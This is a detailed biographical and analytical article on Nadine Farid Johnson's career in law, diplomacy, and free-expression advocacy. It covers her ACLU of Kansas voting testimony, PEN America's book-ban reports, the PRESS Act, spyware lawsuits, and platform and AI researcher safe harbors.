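# Nadine Farid Johnson: career, from law and diplomacy to PEN America and the Knight First Amendment Institute

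## Education and career before PEN America, 1995 to 2021

Nadine Farid Johnson is an American lawyer and former diplomat. She has been policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University since January 2024 and is the first person to hold the post. The institute works on freedom of speech and of the press in the digital age.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech and of the press, among other freedoms. It restrains public bodies, from Congress to local school boards, but not private companies or individuals. People can defend these freedoms through litigation or policy advocacy. In litigation, a lawyer asks a judge to settle a dispute between particular parties, and a court that finds a law unconstitutional can stop the government from enforcing it. Policy advocates try to change laws and rules through legislators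 and agencies, for instance by lobbying or testifying to a committee. They don't need an injured client, but they do need votes, and a bill can fail even if no one has refuted the arguments for it. Farid Johnson's early practice included litigation, while most of her later public work is policy advocacy.

Most published biographies of Nadine Farid Johnson come from organizations that employed or hosted her, and they seldom give dates. Documents from the time are more precise but leave gaps.

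### Education and law practice

Johnson received a B.A. from DePauw University in 1995 and a law degree (J.D.), *cum laude*, from Tulane University Law School in 1998, according to the author note in *Not in My Library* (Farid, 2003), a law journal article she published as Nadine Farid. She also studied national security strategy at the US Naval War College, according to *Nadine Farid Johnson*, her faculty page at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), which gives no date for this and does not mention a degree.

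The ACLU of Kansas (2019) announcement of her hiring names her college as "DePaul University", a different institution, almost certainly by mistake. Every other source that names her college gives DePauw, including Jay Senter's report on the appointment in the *Shawnee Mission Post* that week.

Only one biography, FP4America's *Nadine Farid Johnson*, says she started her career at the US Department of Justice before moving to private practice, and it gives no office, job title or dates. If this is right, she presumably held the job between her graduation in 1998 and the spring of 2003, by which time she was an associate at the New York law firm Darby & Darby. Columbia SIPA and Woodhull Foundation's *Nadine Farid Johnson* both describe her as a former patent litigator, a lawyer who handles lawsuits over whether patents are valid or have been infringed. Neither names the firm, but she most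 likely did this work at Darby & Darby, the only firm named in any of these sources.

The 2003 article criticizes the Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998, which added twenty years to the copyright terms of both existing and new works. An individual author's work was now protected for the author's life plus seventy years. Eric Eldred, who ran a website of older books in the public domain, challenged the act along with others who relied on such works, which anyone may use freely. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court upheld the act by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that the new term was still "limited", as the Constitution's Copyright Clause requires. Congress had also applied earlier extensions to existing copyrights, so that the same rules would cover everyone.

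Farid answered with the contract-law idea of consideration, which requires someone who gains from a bargain to give something in return. The public grants an author a temporary monopoly in exchange for a new work and, later, free use of it. Owners of existing works had given nothing for their extra twenty years. She blamed lobbying, above all by Disney, whose early Mickey Mouse film *Steamboat Willie* was due to enter the public domain in 2003. She also argued that libraries would suffer, because the act's exemption let them copy a published work only in the last twenty years of its term, and then only if it was no longer in normal commercial use and they could not buy a copy at a reasonable price. She discussed several remedies, including making owners pay a fee to keep their rights and returning to a fourteen-year term, which she thought "could be reasonable".

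The contract argument is strong against extensions for old works. It has much less force against longer terms for future ones, where the author does give the public something new. Free speech plays only a small part in the article. Farid called the majority's First Amendment analysis cursory, but she built her own case on the Copyright Clause and on what its framers intended. The ruling still stands. (The journal's website dates Farid's article to August 27, 2019, evidently the day it went online. The issue itself is from spring 2003.)

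### Teaching, diplomacy and Google

Farid Johnson's first academic post was a Climenko Fellowship at Harvard Law School, where she was also a lecturer. According to the school's *Climenko Fellowship* page, fellows teach legal research and writing to first-year students and spend the rest of their time on scholarship, in preparation for the academic job market. In the school's *First-Year Legal Research and Writing Program*, students write several drafts of legal memoranda and practice oral argument, and fellows lead weekly meetings together with library staff and student assistants. Farid Johnson also directed a clinical project at Harvard on pharmaceutical patents and human rights, according to Columbia SIPA. Clinical work in a law school usually means that students work on real problems under supervision.

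She then taught at Gonzaga University in Spokane, Washington, as a professor of law and political science. The ACLU of Kansas lists her courses as constitutional law, comparative constitutional law, international law and intellectual property. FP4America says she was also an administrator there but does not specify her role. None of the biographies gives dates for the Harvard or Gonzaga posts, but both must fall between the spring of 2003 and 2011, when she joined the State Department.

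According to the Associated Press (2019), she joined the State Department in 2011, stayed until 2017 and helped shape policy toward the Middle East and North Africa. These dates match Senter's figure of six years as a diplomat. She had postings in West Africa, the Middle East and Washington, and Columbia SIPA says she also worked on Europe and multilateral affairs (diplomacy among many states, usually through an international body). FP4America mentions several State Department awards. This was the longest of her early posts but is one of the least documented, because the biographies do not name the embassies, her rank or the awards, and do not credit her with any particular policy.

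From 2017 to 2019 she worked for Google in Los Angeles. In July 2019 the Associated Press, citing the *Topeka Capital-Journal*, described her as a manager who oversaw diversity and inclusion initiatives on the Los Angeles campus. The same month, the ACLU of Kansas said that she managed "strategic operations and community engagement efforts" for the site. Both descriptions could fit a single job, but neither includes the duties listed in the other. Her later biographies follow the ACLU's wording.

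### The ACLU of Kansas, 2019 to 2021

On July 15, 2019, Farid Johnson became executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Kansas. She succeeded Micah Kubic, who had left to lead the ACLU's Florida affiliate. Lauren Bonds, who had run the Kansas office in the interim, returned to being its legal director.

The affiliate handled litigation and policy advocacy through separate departments. In the ACLU of Kansas' *2019 Directors' Report*, Bonds counted 20 active cases. The legal staff had settled a First Amendment suit for students in the Shawnee Mission School District and were defending university students whom the state had banned from the Capitol for unfurling a banner in support of Medicaid expansion. The policy department researched proposed laws, testified to legislative committees and lobbied officials. It reported "mixed results" at the state legislature and better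 results in cities, with 12 communities in Johnson County recently passing anti-discrimination ordinances that covered LGBTQ people. Farid Johnson arrived halfway through the year, so some of this work predates her, and the report does not identify which parts were hers.

Her written testimony on House Bill 2512, from February 2020, does carry her name. The bill grew out of a law that Governor Laura Kelly signed in April 2019. According to the Associated Press, the law let local election officials open every polling place in a county to all of the county's voters on Election Day. Until then, voters had to use the one polling place assigned to their address. Counties could choose whether to make the change, but they had to follow regulations that the Kansas secretary of state would write. By early 2020 the secretary, Scott Schwab, had not issued them, and he wanted another year.

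Sedgwick County, which contains Wichita, the state's largest city, did not want to wait for state regulations before letting people vote at any polling place on election day. It already let them use any open site during the advance voting period. On January 28, 26 representatives from both parties introduced the Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2512* (2020). Under the bill, the county's election officer "shall allow" voters to use any polling place in the county in the 2020 primary and general elections, even if the state regulations did not yet exist.

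Writing for the ACLU of Kansas as Nadine F. Johnson, she supported the bill as a way to raise voter turnout. Turnout in Kansas had been 59.2% in the 2016 presidential election, 34th in the country, compared with nearly 75% in the states with the highest turnout. In the 2018 midterms it was slightly over 50%. Kansas ranked 40th for the share of eligible voters who were registered, and one study had ranked it the ninth-hardest state to vote in. She argued that a choice of polling places would remove some of the obstacles, and that a trial in Sedgwick County would produce data for the rest of the state. To show that the county could manage it, she quoted its election commissioner, Tabitha Lehman, who had testified in 2019 that her office had "the technology and the expertise".

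The figures show that Kansas had a turnout problem, but not that a choice of polling places would fix it. The testimony cites no evidence from the states that had already tried the idea. KMUW's *Kansas’ New Elections Chief Sparks Own Voting-Rights Dispute* (2020) put the number of states with such laws at sixteen, starting with Colorado in 2004. The testimony also describes the bill as giving county officials "the option" to open up voting. They already had that option, subject to the missing regulations, and the bill would have made it a duty for 2020.

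That difference mattered to Lehman, who opposed the bill. In a letter dated February 5, a day after the date on Farid Johnson's testimony, Lehman (2020) wrote that the bill would take away her discretion and force her to go ahead even if something unexpected went wrong with a vendor. She was also worried because the secretary of state's office had announced on the afternoon of February 4 that it was changing how counties connect to the state's voter registration database. She did not know how this would affect the database's link to the electronic pollbooks, the digital lists that poll workers use to check voters in. Deborah Shaar of the Wichita radio station KMUW reported that Lehman expected to need at least 30 extra workstations and worried about office space and electrical power. Lehman still wanted to let people vote anywhere in the county, but starting in 2021. Farid Johnson had quoted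 Lehman in support of the bill, but may have had no chance to learn of the database change before writing her testimony.

Schwab objected to the bill on security grounds. He told lawmakers that other states had typically taken three or four years to work out the computer and security problems, and he cited foreign attempts to influence elections and the trouble with new technology at that month's Iowa caucuses. He also said Election Day differs from advance voting because, if the check-in system crashes, voters cannot come back the next day or ask for a mail ballot, and there are far more voters at dozens more sites.

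Supporters of the bill thought the danger was exaggerated. County Commissioner Jim Howell, a former Republican legislator, said that Sedgwick County could already update its voter records in real time, using the kind of encryption that banks use. Representative John Carmichael, a Wichita Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, accused Schwab of voter suppression. Opinion did not divide strictly by party, though. KMUW also quoted the clerk of Douglas County, an elected Democrat, who kept the voter lists at his polling places unconnected for security reasons. Schwab's point about crashes seems the strongest objection, because a system that has worked well in advance voting may still fail under the load of a presidential election. But that is an argument for testing the system first, and Lehman's office had been confident enough to ask for the change a year earlier.

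The House Committee on Elections heard the bill on February 6. According to the Kansas Legislature's *Minutes for HB2512* (2020), Farid Johnson testified only in writing, alongside written support from a county commissioner and the League of Women Voters, while Schwab opposed the bill in person. (The official bill history lists the hearing as canceled, which the minutes contradict.) Six days later, Nick Gosnell (2020) quoted Paul Waggoner, a committee member who had co-sponsored the bill, in *Waggoner comments on work in House Elections committee* for the *Hutch Post*. Waggoner said that voting at any polling place was "kind of on hold" in Kansas, and that Schwab was "not too favorable" to making an exception for Sedgwick County. The bill died in committee on May 21, 2020, according to the Kansas Legislature's *HB 2512* (2020) page.

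Carmichael tried again the next January with the Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2036* (2021), which would have imposed the same duty on Sedgwick County permanently, starting with the 2021 primary. The change still has not happened. Under Sedgwick County's *2026 Election Kit* (2026), people can vote early at any open site but must use their assigned polling place on Election Day.

Farid Johnson joined the ACLU of Kansas in June 2019 and left on July 2, 2021, according to Kansas Reflector's *Kansas ACLU's executive director steps down*. However, the ACLU's July 2019 announcement said she would start on July 15, and the Associated Press reported that week that she would start the following Monday. She left Kansas for PEN America, a writers' organization that defends free expression, to lead its Washington office.

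## PEN America: the Washington office and free expression programs, 2021 to 2023

PEN America is a nonprofit that works in the United States and abroad. Its Washington office, which opened in 2017, advocates before Congress, the White House and federal agencies on policy issues such as imprisoned writers, local news and school book bans.

Farid Johnson succeeded Thomas O. Melia as PEN America's Washington director after he left to work for Senator Ben Cardin. She presumably started soon after leaving Kansas in July 2021, though PEN America's announcement of her appointment is undated. She was in the post by April 2022, when a report on book bans gave her name and title. She took charge of all the group's advocacy with the US government and its joint work with other human rights groups in Washington.

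Farid Johnson's title changed in the summer of 2022. She was still Washington director when she criticized a ruling by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that upheld a law against boycotts. Judging by the order of PEN America's statements, she made the criticism no later than early July. By September 19 she was managing director of PEN America Washington and Free Expression Programs. Her colleague Summer Lopez, who had been senior director for free expression programs in April, had become chief program officer. Farid Johnson therefore seems to have taken on some management of PEN America's research and campaigns in addition to her work with the government. For instance, she helped review and edit the group's September report on book bans, as Lopez had done for the one in April. Her 2023 biography on the Woodhull Foundation's website describes only the Washington side of the job,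 listing foreign policy, technology, privacy, press freedom and educational censorship, PEN America's term for book removals in schools and laws restricting what may be taught.

### The reports on school book bans

PEN America published two reports called *Banned in the USA* in 2022, and Farid Johnson co-wrote only the first. She and Jonathan Friedman, who ran the group's work on free expression in education, are the named writers of PEN America's first *Banned in the USA*, which came out on April 7, according to Common Dreams (2022). The acknowledgments in PEN America's second report, *Banned in the USA: The Growing Movement to Censor Books in Schools*, name Friedman alone as the writer and list her as one of three colleagues who reviewed and edited it, but her Woodhull biography calls her a co-author. The confusion may come from the *Brooklyn Eagle*, which republished the text under both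 names on September 29 as Friedman and Johnson's *Banned in the USA* (2022).

Researchers compiled the figures from news stories, school district websites and correspondence with librarians, authors and teachers. They recorded a ban when a school or district removed a previously available book, or restricted students' access to it, because of its content. The pressure could come from parents, administrators or politicians, and a removal counted even if it lasted only one day. They did not count decisions about which books to buy, educators' initial choice of a suitable grade level, regular curriculum reviews, or the removal of old stock for reasons unrelated to content. A title removed by ten districts counted as ten bans.

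| | April 2022 report | September 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to March 2022 | July 2021 to June 2022 |
| Bans | 1,586 | 2,532 |
| Different titles | 1,145 | 1,648 |
| School districts | 86 | 138 |
| States | 26 | 32 |
| Bans "pending investigation" | 731 | 1,375 |

PEN America released the second report on September 19, according to the Los Angeles Times' *School book bans have seen an unprecedented surge this year* (2022). Most of the increase came from bans that had happened before April but that PEN America had not known about. Of the titles in the full-year count, 41% had LGBTQ+ themes or prominent LGBTQ+ characters, 40% had prominent characters of color, and 22% had sexual content (a book could fall into several categories). PEN America said that organized groups such as Moms for Liberty had played a role in at least half of the bans. It could link 20% of the bans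 directly to the groups, but for about another 30% it had only signs of likely influence, such as similar language or tactics.

Friedman and Farid Johnson based their legal argument on *Board of Education v. Pico*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about a school board that had removed library books. Under *Pico*, boards have broad discretion, but they may not remove library books simply because they dislike the ideas in them, and they should follow regular, unbiased procedures. Friedman and Farid Johnson therefore examined the process behind the bans and found that 98% departed from guidelines by the American Library Association and the National Coalition Against Censorship, which call for a written complaint and a review committee, and for the book to stay on the shelf until the committee decides.

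These guidelines are only recommendations, so a district that ignores them has not necessarily violated the First Amendment. *Pico* is also weaker support than the April report suggests. The September report acknowledges that it was a plurality decision, which means no majority of the justices agreed on the reasoning.

The main attack on the figures came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *Are School Libraries Banning Thousands of Books?* (Greene and Doan, 2023) began by quoting Farid Johnson, who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the country was seeing "a resurgence of widespread censorship". Greene and Doan searched the districts' online library catalogs and found that 74% of the books PEN America had reported as banned were listed as available. In Edmond, Oklahoma, where PEN America had reported a ban on *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the library had ten copies and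 students had borrowed two of them. They thought most reasonable people would consider many of the books they could not find, such as *Gender Queer*, unsuitable for a school library. They argued that parents who object to such books are not book banners, and that teachers and librarians should not make these choices without democratic oversight or input from parents.

*The Book Ban Mirage* (Greene, Eden and Marino, July 2023) gave fuller figures. (Marino and Doan are the same person.) Of 1,868 books in districts with public catalogs, 1,378 were still listed, including 80% of those that PEN America had marked as pending investigation. The paper reported that 42% of books under outright library bans were still listed, or 363 out of 853. The 853 can't be right, because PEN America had recorded only 670 such bans nationwide. Subtracting the pending cases from the paper's total of 1,868 leaves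 607, which would raise the share to about 60% and strengthen the paper's argument. Max Eden repeated the main finding to the Senate Judiciary Committee that September, and Eden (2023) cited Friedman and Farid Johnson's report as the one he was criticizing.

Greene and his colleagues also pointed out that three districts accounted for 47% of the national count. These were probably Central York in Pennsylvania, North East in Texas and Collierville in Tennessee, where PEN America reported 441, 432 and 327 removals. Central York reversed its ban after students protested. North East decided to remove 110 titles permanently and move 11 to schools with older students, and was reportedly returning the rest. Collierville had pulled its books in anticipation of a state law that never passed.

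Suzanne Trimel, a senior communications adviser at PEN America, replied for the group in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Banned Book List Contains Books That Aren’t Actually Banned*. She said the group had always recorded cases where students' access had been diminished, even temporarily, and that some books were back because students and parents had campaigned for them. Reviews can also be slow. PEN America's later report *Spineless Shelves* gave the example of Beaufort County, South Carolina, which immediately pulled 97 books when people challenged them in October 2022, and described such books as staying out of reach for long periods.

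This answers much of the objection. A book that was in the catalog in 2023 may still have been off the shelf a year earlier, and PEN America had said openly that it counted temporary removals. But some entries were apparently wrong. According to a columnist in The Gazette, PEN America updated its index in April 2023 and no longer listed *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Color Purple* or *Of Mice and Men* as banned in the districts it had previously named. The word "ban" is also a problem, because most people who hear that schools banned 2,532 books will probably think students can no longer get them, when more than half of these bans were removals pending a review.

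The Department of Education later sided with the critics. On January 24, 2025, a year after Farid Johnson left PEN America, it dismissed complaints about book bans and called them a "hoax", according to infoDOCKET (2025). PEN America responded that it had recorded nearly 16,000 bans since 2021.

### Testimony to Congress in March 2023

Farid Johnson testified for PEN America on March 23, 2023, before the House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Constitution and Limited Government. Alliance Defending Freedom, a legal group whose lawyer also testified, gave the hearing's title as "Free Speech: The Biden Administration's Chilling of Parents' Fundamental Rights" in *ADF attorney to testify in support of parental rights* (2023). The hearing focused mainly on an October 4, 2021, memo in which Attorney General Merrick Garland told federal law enforcement to open lines of communication for reporting threats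 against school boards. Republicans argued that the memo had discouraged parents from speaking at board meetings, as News From The States' *DOJ memo on threats to local school boards lambasted by Republicans* reported. Parents told the subcommittee that the Justice Department had tried to intimidate and silence them, according to Catholic World Report's *Parents at school board meetings were subject to FBI intimidation, witnesses say* (2023).

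In her opening statement, which PEN America published, Farid Johnson spoke about what she called "the broadest attack on First Amendment rights in schools and universities" in generations, but did not mention the memo. She said PEN America had tracked 303 bills in 44 states that would restrict teaching, which it calls "educational gag orders", and more than 2,500 book bans affecting 4 million children. She compared these measures to censorship in apartheid South Africa, Nazi Germany, Iran, Hungary and Russia.

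She did not say how many of the 303 bills had become law. The 4 million is the total enrollment of the districts where bans occurred, and many of those children probably attended schools that removed no books or never wanted the banned ones.

Her argument about parents was better. She agreed that they have a right to know what their children are learning and to complain about it, and conceded that some teaching materials are "tendentious or heavy-handed". But when a few parents get a school board to remove a book, they are using the government to decide for every other family. Greene and Doan would answer that someone has to decide what a school library holds, and that voters can at least hold a board to account. That is a good reason to let boards choose books, but a weaker one for letting them remove books because they dislike the ideas, which was the problem in *Pico*.

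### Other advocacy

Much of her work concerned writers abroad. In May 2022 she went to the White House with a group that included PEN Ukraine president Andrey Kurkov and Kateryna Yesypenko, whose husband Vladislav was one of the journalists imprisoned in Russian-occupied Crimea. PEN America's *Washington, DC Office* includes a photograph of their meeting with Robert Berschinski, the National Security Council's senior director for democracy and human rights. In July, after Myanmar's military government secretly executed four democracy activists, she and her colleague Liesl Gerntholtz wrote an article for PEN America calling on the US government to press the junta to prevent further abuses.

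In September 2022, she praised congressional resolutions against book bans, calling the bans "a blatant affront to free expression" in a PEN America statement. Such resolutions express an opinion and do not bind school boards. In June 2023, she responded to the White House's announcement that it would appoint a coordinator to deal with book bans. PEN America said the announcement treated the crisis "with deserved seriousness".

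PEN America says its Washington office gave input on more than 40 bills during the 2021–2022 Congress. It does not say which bills Farid Johnson worked on or whether any changed as a result.

### *Speech in the Machine*

Her last major publication at PEN America was *Speech in the Machine*, a white paper on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Lopez was the lead author, and Farid Johnson and Liz Woolery, who led the group's digital policy work, were co-authors. The Centre for Free Expression dates the paper July 31, 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The three authors called it an initial issue brief and admitted that "much of the risk assessment at this stage is speculative".

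They saw benefits for free expression, including help for people with disabilities and new tools for artists. They worried mainly that generative AI would make existing threats, especially disinformation and online abuse, cheaper to carry out and larger in scale. They also thought that people who know how easily a machine can write something convincing may stop trusting what they read, even when it is true.

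The paper also described subtler dangers. In one study it cited, some people wrote with an AI assistant that was biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say they held that view. A filter that blocks the word "queer" because it can be a slur may also keep a system from writing about people who use it for themselves.

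The authors were wary of regulation as well, since authoritarian governments could use fears about AI as an excuse for censorship and democracies could restrict speech by legislating in haste. Policymakers at the time often contrasted the European Union's proposed AI Act, which sorted uses of AI by risk, with the Biden administration's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Lopez, Farid Johnson and Woolery considered this a false choice and wanted rules that took account of both rights and risks. They recommended that governments consult writers, journalists and free expression experts, review the rules regularly, and publish the results of any audits they require. Companies should offer appeals when AI makes decisions, such as removing a post, and should get consent from writers and artists, credit them and pay them when training AI on their copyrighted work. (Farid Johnson's 2003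 article had argued for shorter copyright terms, but the two positions are compatible: one is about how long protection lasts and the other about what it covers.)

Some of this advice is too general to settle hard cases. For example, the recommendation that companies identify and disable "revenue structures that reward harmful content" does not specify who should decide what is harmful. A company that judged badly could suppress a lot of legitimate speech without violating the First Amendment.

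Most concretely, they asked Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate bill from June 2023 meant to give outside researchers access to data from online platforms. They also wanted regulators to secure researchers' access to the algorithms and data behind AI systems. The bill had not passed when that Congress ended. Farid Johnson continued to work on researchers' access after she moved to Columbia.

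## Policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute since 2024

Columbia University and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation founded the institute in 2016, according to its *About the Knight Institute*. At first, the institute worked mainly through litigation, research and public education. In its best-known early case, it sued President Trump for blocking critics from his Twitter account. It argued that the account was a public forum, from which the government may not exclude people for their opinions, and two courts agreed.

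The institute did some policy advocacy before it had a policy department. In 2018 it asked Facebook to let researchers study the platform more freely. In 2022 it published a draft bill on the subject and endorsed a press shield bill. Farid Johnson inherited the institute's existing positions on both issues.

The Knight First Amendment Institute announced that she would arrive "in January". The announcement is undated, but it describes the institute as seven years old, which suggests 2023, and she was commenting on legislation as policy director by January 19, 2024. Her job was to build a policy program and help train people to defend free speech and the press. According to the institute's *Policy* page, the program briefs legislators, works with other advocacy groups and holds meetings. Litigation remains separate from this work. For example, she was not among the lawyers the institute listed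 when it sued in October 2026 over the White House's exclusion of journalists.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's undated *Staff* page lists her as policy director, and she used the title when she testified to the Senate in March 2026. She also teaches at Columbia SIPA and is a non-resident senior fellow at the Center for International Policy, a foreign policy think tank, according to FP4America. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a separate organization at Georgetown University, lists her as a co-author of two reports, not as an employee. *Better Feeds* is about the design of recommendation algorithms, and *Better Access* is about researchers' access to the most influential public posts and accounts. The reports have 16 and 20 authors respectively, so it is hard to know what she contributed.

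### The PRESS Act

A press shield law limits when the government can force journalists to reveal sources or unpublished material. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before grand juries, but said that Congress could pass a law protecting them. Congress has never passed one, and federal courts have disagreed about how much protection journalists have without it.

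The PRESS Act would bar federal law enforcement from forcing journalists to disclose protected information, with narrow exceptions such as preventing terrorism or imminent violence. It would also cover information that phone companies, social media companies and other third parties hold for journalists, so that investigators couldn't get around the law by, for example, asking a phone company for a reporter's call records. The House passed the bill without opposition on January 18, 2024. The next day, the Knight First Amendment Institute published a statement in which Farid Johnson called the bill "critical to a free press" and urged the Senate to pass it.

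She testified for the bill on April 11, 2024, before the House subcommittee that had heard her on school censorship a year earlier. The House Judiciary Committee's *Fighting for a free press* (2024) lists three other witnesses. One was Catherine Herridge, a former Fox News reporter whom a court had held in contempt for refusing to name her sources. Her fine of $800 a day was suspended while she appealed. Farid Johnson told the subcommittee that reporters need to be able to promise confidentiality, and that the bill would replace the courts' differing approaches with one predictable rule. She also praised the bill's broad definition of a journalist. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that she wanted the bill to protect people "whether writing for The Washington Post or offering a subscription on Substack".

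All four witnesses were journalists or represented groups that supported the press, so the hearing was not much of a test for the bill. The serious opposition was in the Senate. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had argued since 2022 that the bill would encourage damaging leaks and give journalists a privilege that other citizens lack. In November 2024, President-elect Trump told Republicans to kill it. When Senator Ron Wyden tried to pass it by unanimous consent on December 10, Cotton objected, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

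Cotton was right that the bill would make some leakers harder to catch, because it has no general exception for classified information and defines journalists broadly. But the bill would not make leaking legal, and investigators could still search the government's own records and question its employees. A narrower definition of a journalist would also leave the government to decide who counts as a real one. Farid Johnson's argument about predictability looks stronger since April 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew Justice Department rules that had sharply limited demands for reporters' records. Any later attorney general can restore or withdraw such rules.

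### Spyware

Spyware can expose a journalist's sources without a subpoena. The best-known example is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. A customer can install it on a phone without the owner clicking on anything, then read the phone's contents, take photos and record sound. Farid Johnson wrote about spyware victims in *Unlocking Justice*, which Just Security published after a July 8, 2025, court ruling that it discusses. She argued that Congress should help victims sue in US courts.

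She counted at least three lawsuits by individual victims against NSO in federal courts, which had run into two obstacles. The first is personal jurisdiction, which a court has over a foreign company only if the company has enough connection to the place where the court sits. A court in Virginia dismissed a suit by the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi for lack of personal jurisdiction, and an appeals court agreed. The second is *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a case better suited to another country's courts. In March 2024 a court in California used it to dismiss *Dada v. NSO Group*, a suit by journalists and others at El Faro, a Central American news outlet. The institute's lawyers represent the plaintiffs, as Farid Johnson disclosed in the article.

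She proposed an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The amendment would let a victim sue in the US if the spyware maker had used an American company's software, services or servers to develop or deliver the spyware. The victim would sue in the district where that company is incorporated or has its headquarters. For an iPhone user, that would normally include Northern California, where Apple is based.

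The main objection is that these cases are too foreign. NSO is Israeli, its customers are governments, and there is no public record of Pegasus infecting a phone with a US number. Farid Johnson conceded that judges' hesitation "may seem reasonable", but argued that Pegasus exploits American companies' products, which harms US security and economic interests. She added that victims are unlikely to get a fair hearing in countries such as Saudi Arabia or El Salvador, and cited a *Guardian* report that Israel had taken "extraordinary measures" to undermine WhatsApp's suit against NSO.

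I think this answers the objection in principle, but the amendment might not do enough.

As she acknowledged, plaintiffs would still have to establish personal jurisdiction, so it would not have saved the Khashoggi suit. A judge can also apply *forum non conveniens* to a case filed in a permitted district, so Congress would probably have to restrict the doctrine itself. She noted that Congress has done this in other areas of law.

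Companies have had more success than individuals. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million from NSO. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. Bernard (2025), in *Legal and Policy Responses to Spyware*, cited the law professor Asaf Lubin's view that the case set little precedent for other victims, partly because few of them have as much money as WhatsApp's owner, Meta. On July 8, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the dismissal of the El Faro journalists' case and told the lower court to reconsider whether California was a suitable place for it.

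### Independent research on platforms and AI

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, can also threaten the researchers Farid Johnson wants to protect. Social media companies generally forbid researchers to collect data with automated tools or to open accounts just for research. Researchers who do so anyway may lose their accounts or be sued for breach of contract, and some companies have claimed that breaking their terms also violates the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act but left open whether a contract alone can make access illegal.

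The institute's remedy is a researcher safe harbor, which would legally protect people who study a platform in good faith and under set conditions, even where its terms of service forbid their methods. Alex Abdo and four co-authors set it out in a 2022 white paper for the institute, *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, two years before Farid Johnson arrived. One of their examples was Ad Observer, a browser extension from researchers at New York University. Volunteers used it to share the ads that Facebook showed them, and the researchers found that Facebook's public archive of political ads was missing tens of thousands. Facebook told the researchers to stop and, when they refused, suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from its official research tools.

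Under the draft bill, researchers could use automated tools, volunteers or research accounts to collect public information and information about ads, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could add other kinds of information. Their project would have to aim to inform the public, and they could not use the data for anything else or give it to a government. They would also have to protect users' privacy, take reasonable steps to avoid misleading users, and not materially burden the platform's operation. Anyone who met these conditions would be protected from civil and criminal liability, even without a university post or press credentials. Platforms could still put up technical barriers, but could not successfully sue a researcher who got around them while meeting the conditions.

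In 2018, Facebook considered a similar exception to its terms but refused to make one, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad ones. Abdo and his co-authors answered that the law already makes such distinctions, for instance when it allows research on medical records. That is true, but medical researchers often need approval before they start. Under the safe harbor, researchers would judge for themselves whether they qualified, and a court would check only if someone sued. By then a dishonest researcher might have copied and sold the data. However, requiring approval from the platforms would let them block research that embarrassed them. The safe harbor would also leave them free to sue anyone who broke its conditions.

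The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Farid Johnson supported at PEN America, includes a version of the safe harbor. Researchers would request the companies' data through the National Science Foundation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* reported that Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy have since reintroduced the bill. The statement's place in the institute's publication list suggests a date between November 2025 and April 2026.

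People who test AI systems have a similar problem. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor for outside AI evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explained that people who look for security holes in ordinary software have established reporting procedures and some legal protection, while people who test AI for safety have nothing comparable.

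A year later, in *Responsible AI Regulation*, Farid Johnson endorsed a more detailed plan for flaw reporting, in which outsiders report faults in an AI system to those who can fix them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, had proposed the plan. Someone who finds a flaw would fill in a standard report that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the problem. The developer would have a program for receiving such reports and would promise not to take legal action against people who followed its rules. A coordinating center would then pass the report to other developers whose systems might have the same flaw. Farid Johnson wrote that many researchers currently tell only one company or keep quiet.

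The last step matters because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. It is also risky, because anyone who can reproduce a flaw from a report can also exploit it, and sharing the report with more companies makes a leak more likely. Developers could also object that they cannot easily tell a researcher who asks a model for bomb-making instructions from a criminal who wants them. Rules on what testers may do and how long they must wait before publishing would reduce but not remove these risks, which her article does not discuss.

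### State AI laws

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, House leaders were reportedly thinking of putting preemption into the annual defense bill, and the White House was planning an executive order against state AI laws.

Farid Johnson opposed both in the institute's *Knight Institute Opposes Government's Proposal to Preempt State AI Regulations*. She said that sweeping preemption would raise constitutional concerns, which she did not specify, and would be "a shortsighted mistake with long-lasting consequences". She wanted Congress and the White House to write rules that would protect AI safety research and users' privacy, guard against hacking and misuse, and limit the government's use of AI.

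The case for a single national rule is that AI companies sell the same product everywhere. If states disagree, a company must follow many sets of rules or apply the strictest one nationwide, which in effect lets one large state legislate for the rest. At a House hearing that September, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had urged Congress to act promptly. The hearing's title framed the choice as a nationwide strategy or "Californication". ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (June 2026) said preemption would prevent fragmented regulation and help the US compete, while existing laws would continue to apply.

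This argument is strongest for rules about how companies build and test models, since a company can't easily train a different model for each state. It is weaker for rules about how a local employer or school uses AI. Farid Johnson did not distinguish between the two in her brief statement. She also did not raise the problem of preemption's timing. If Congress cancels state laws before it agrees on federal ones, there may be no AI-specific rules for years.

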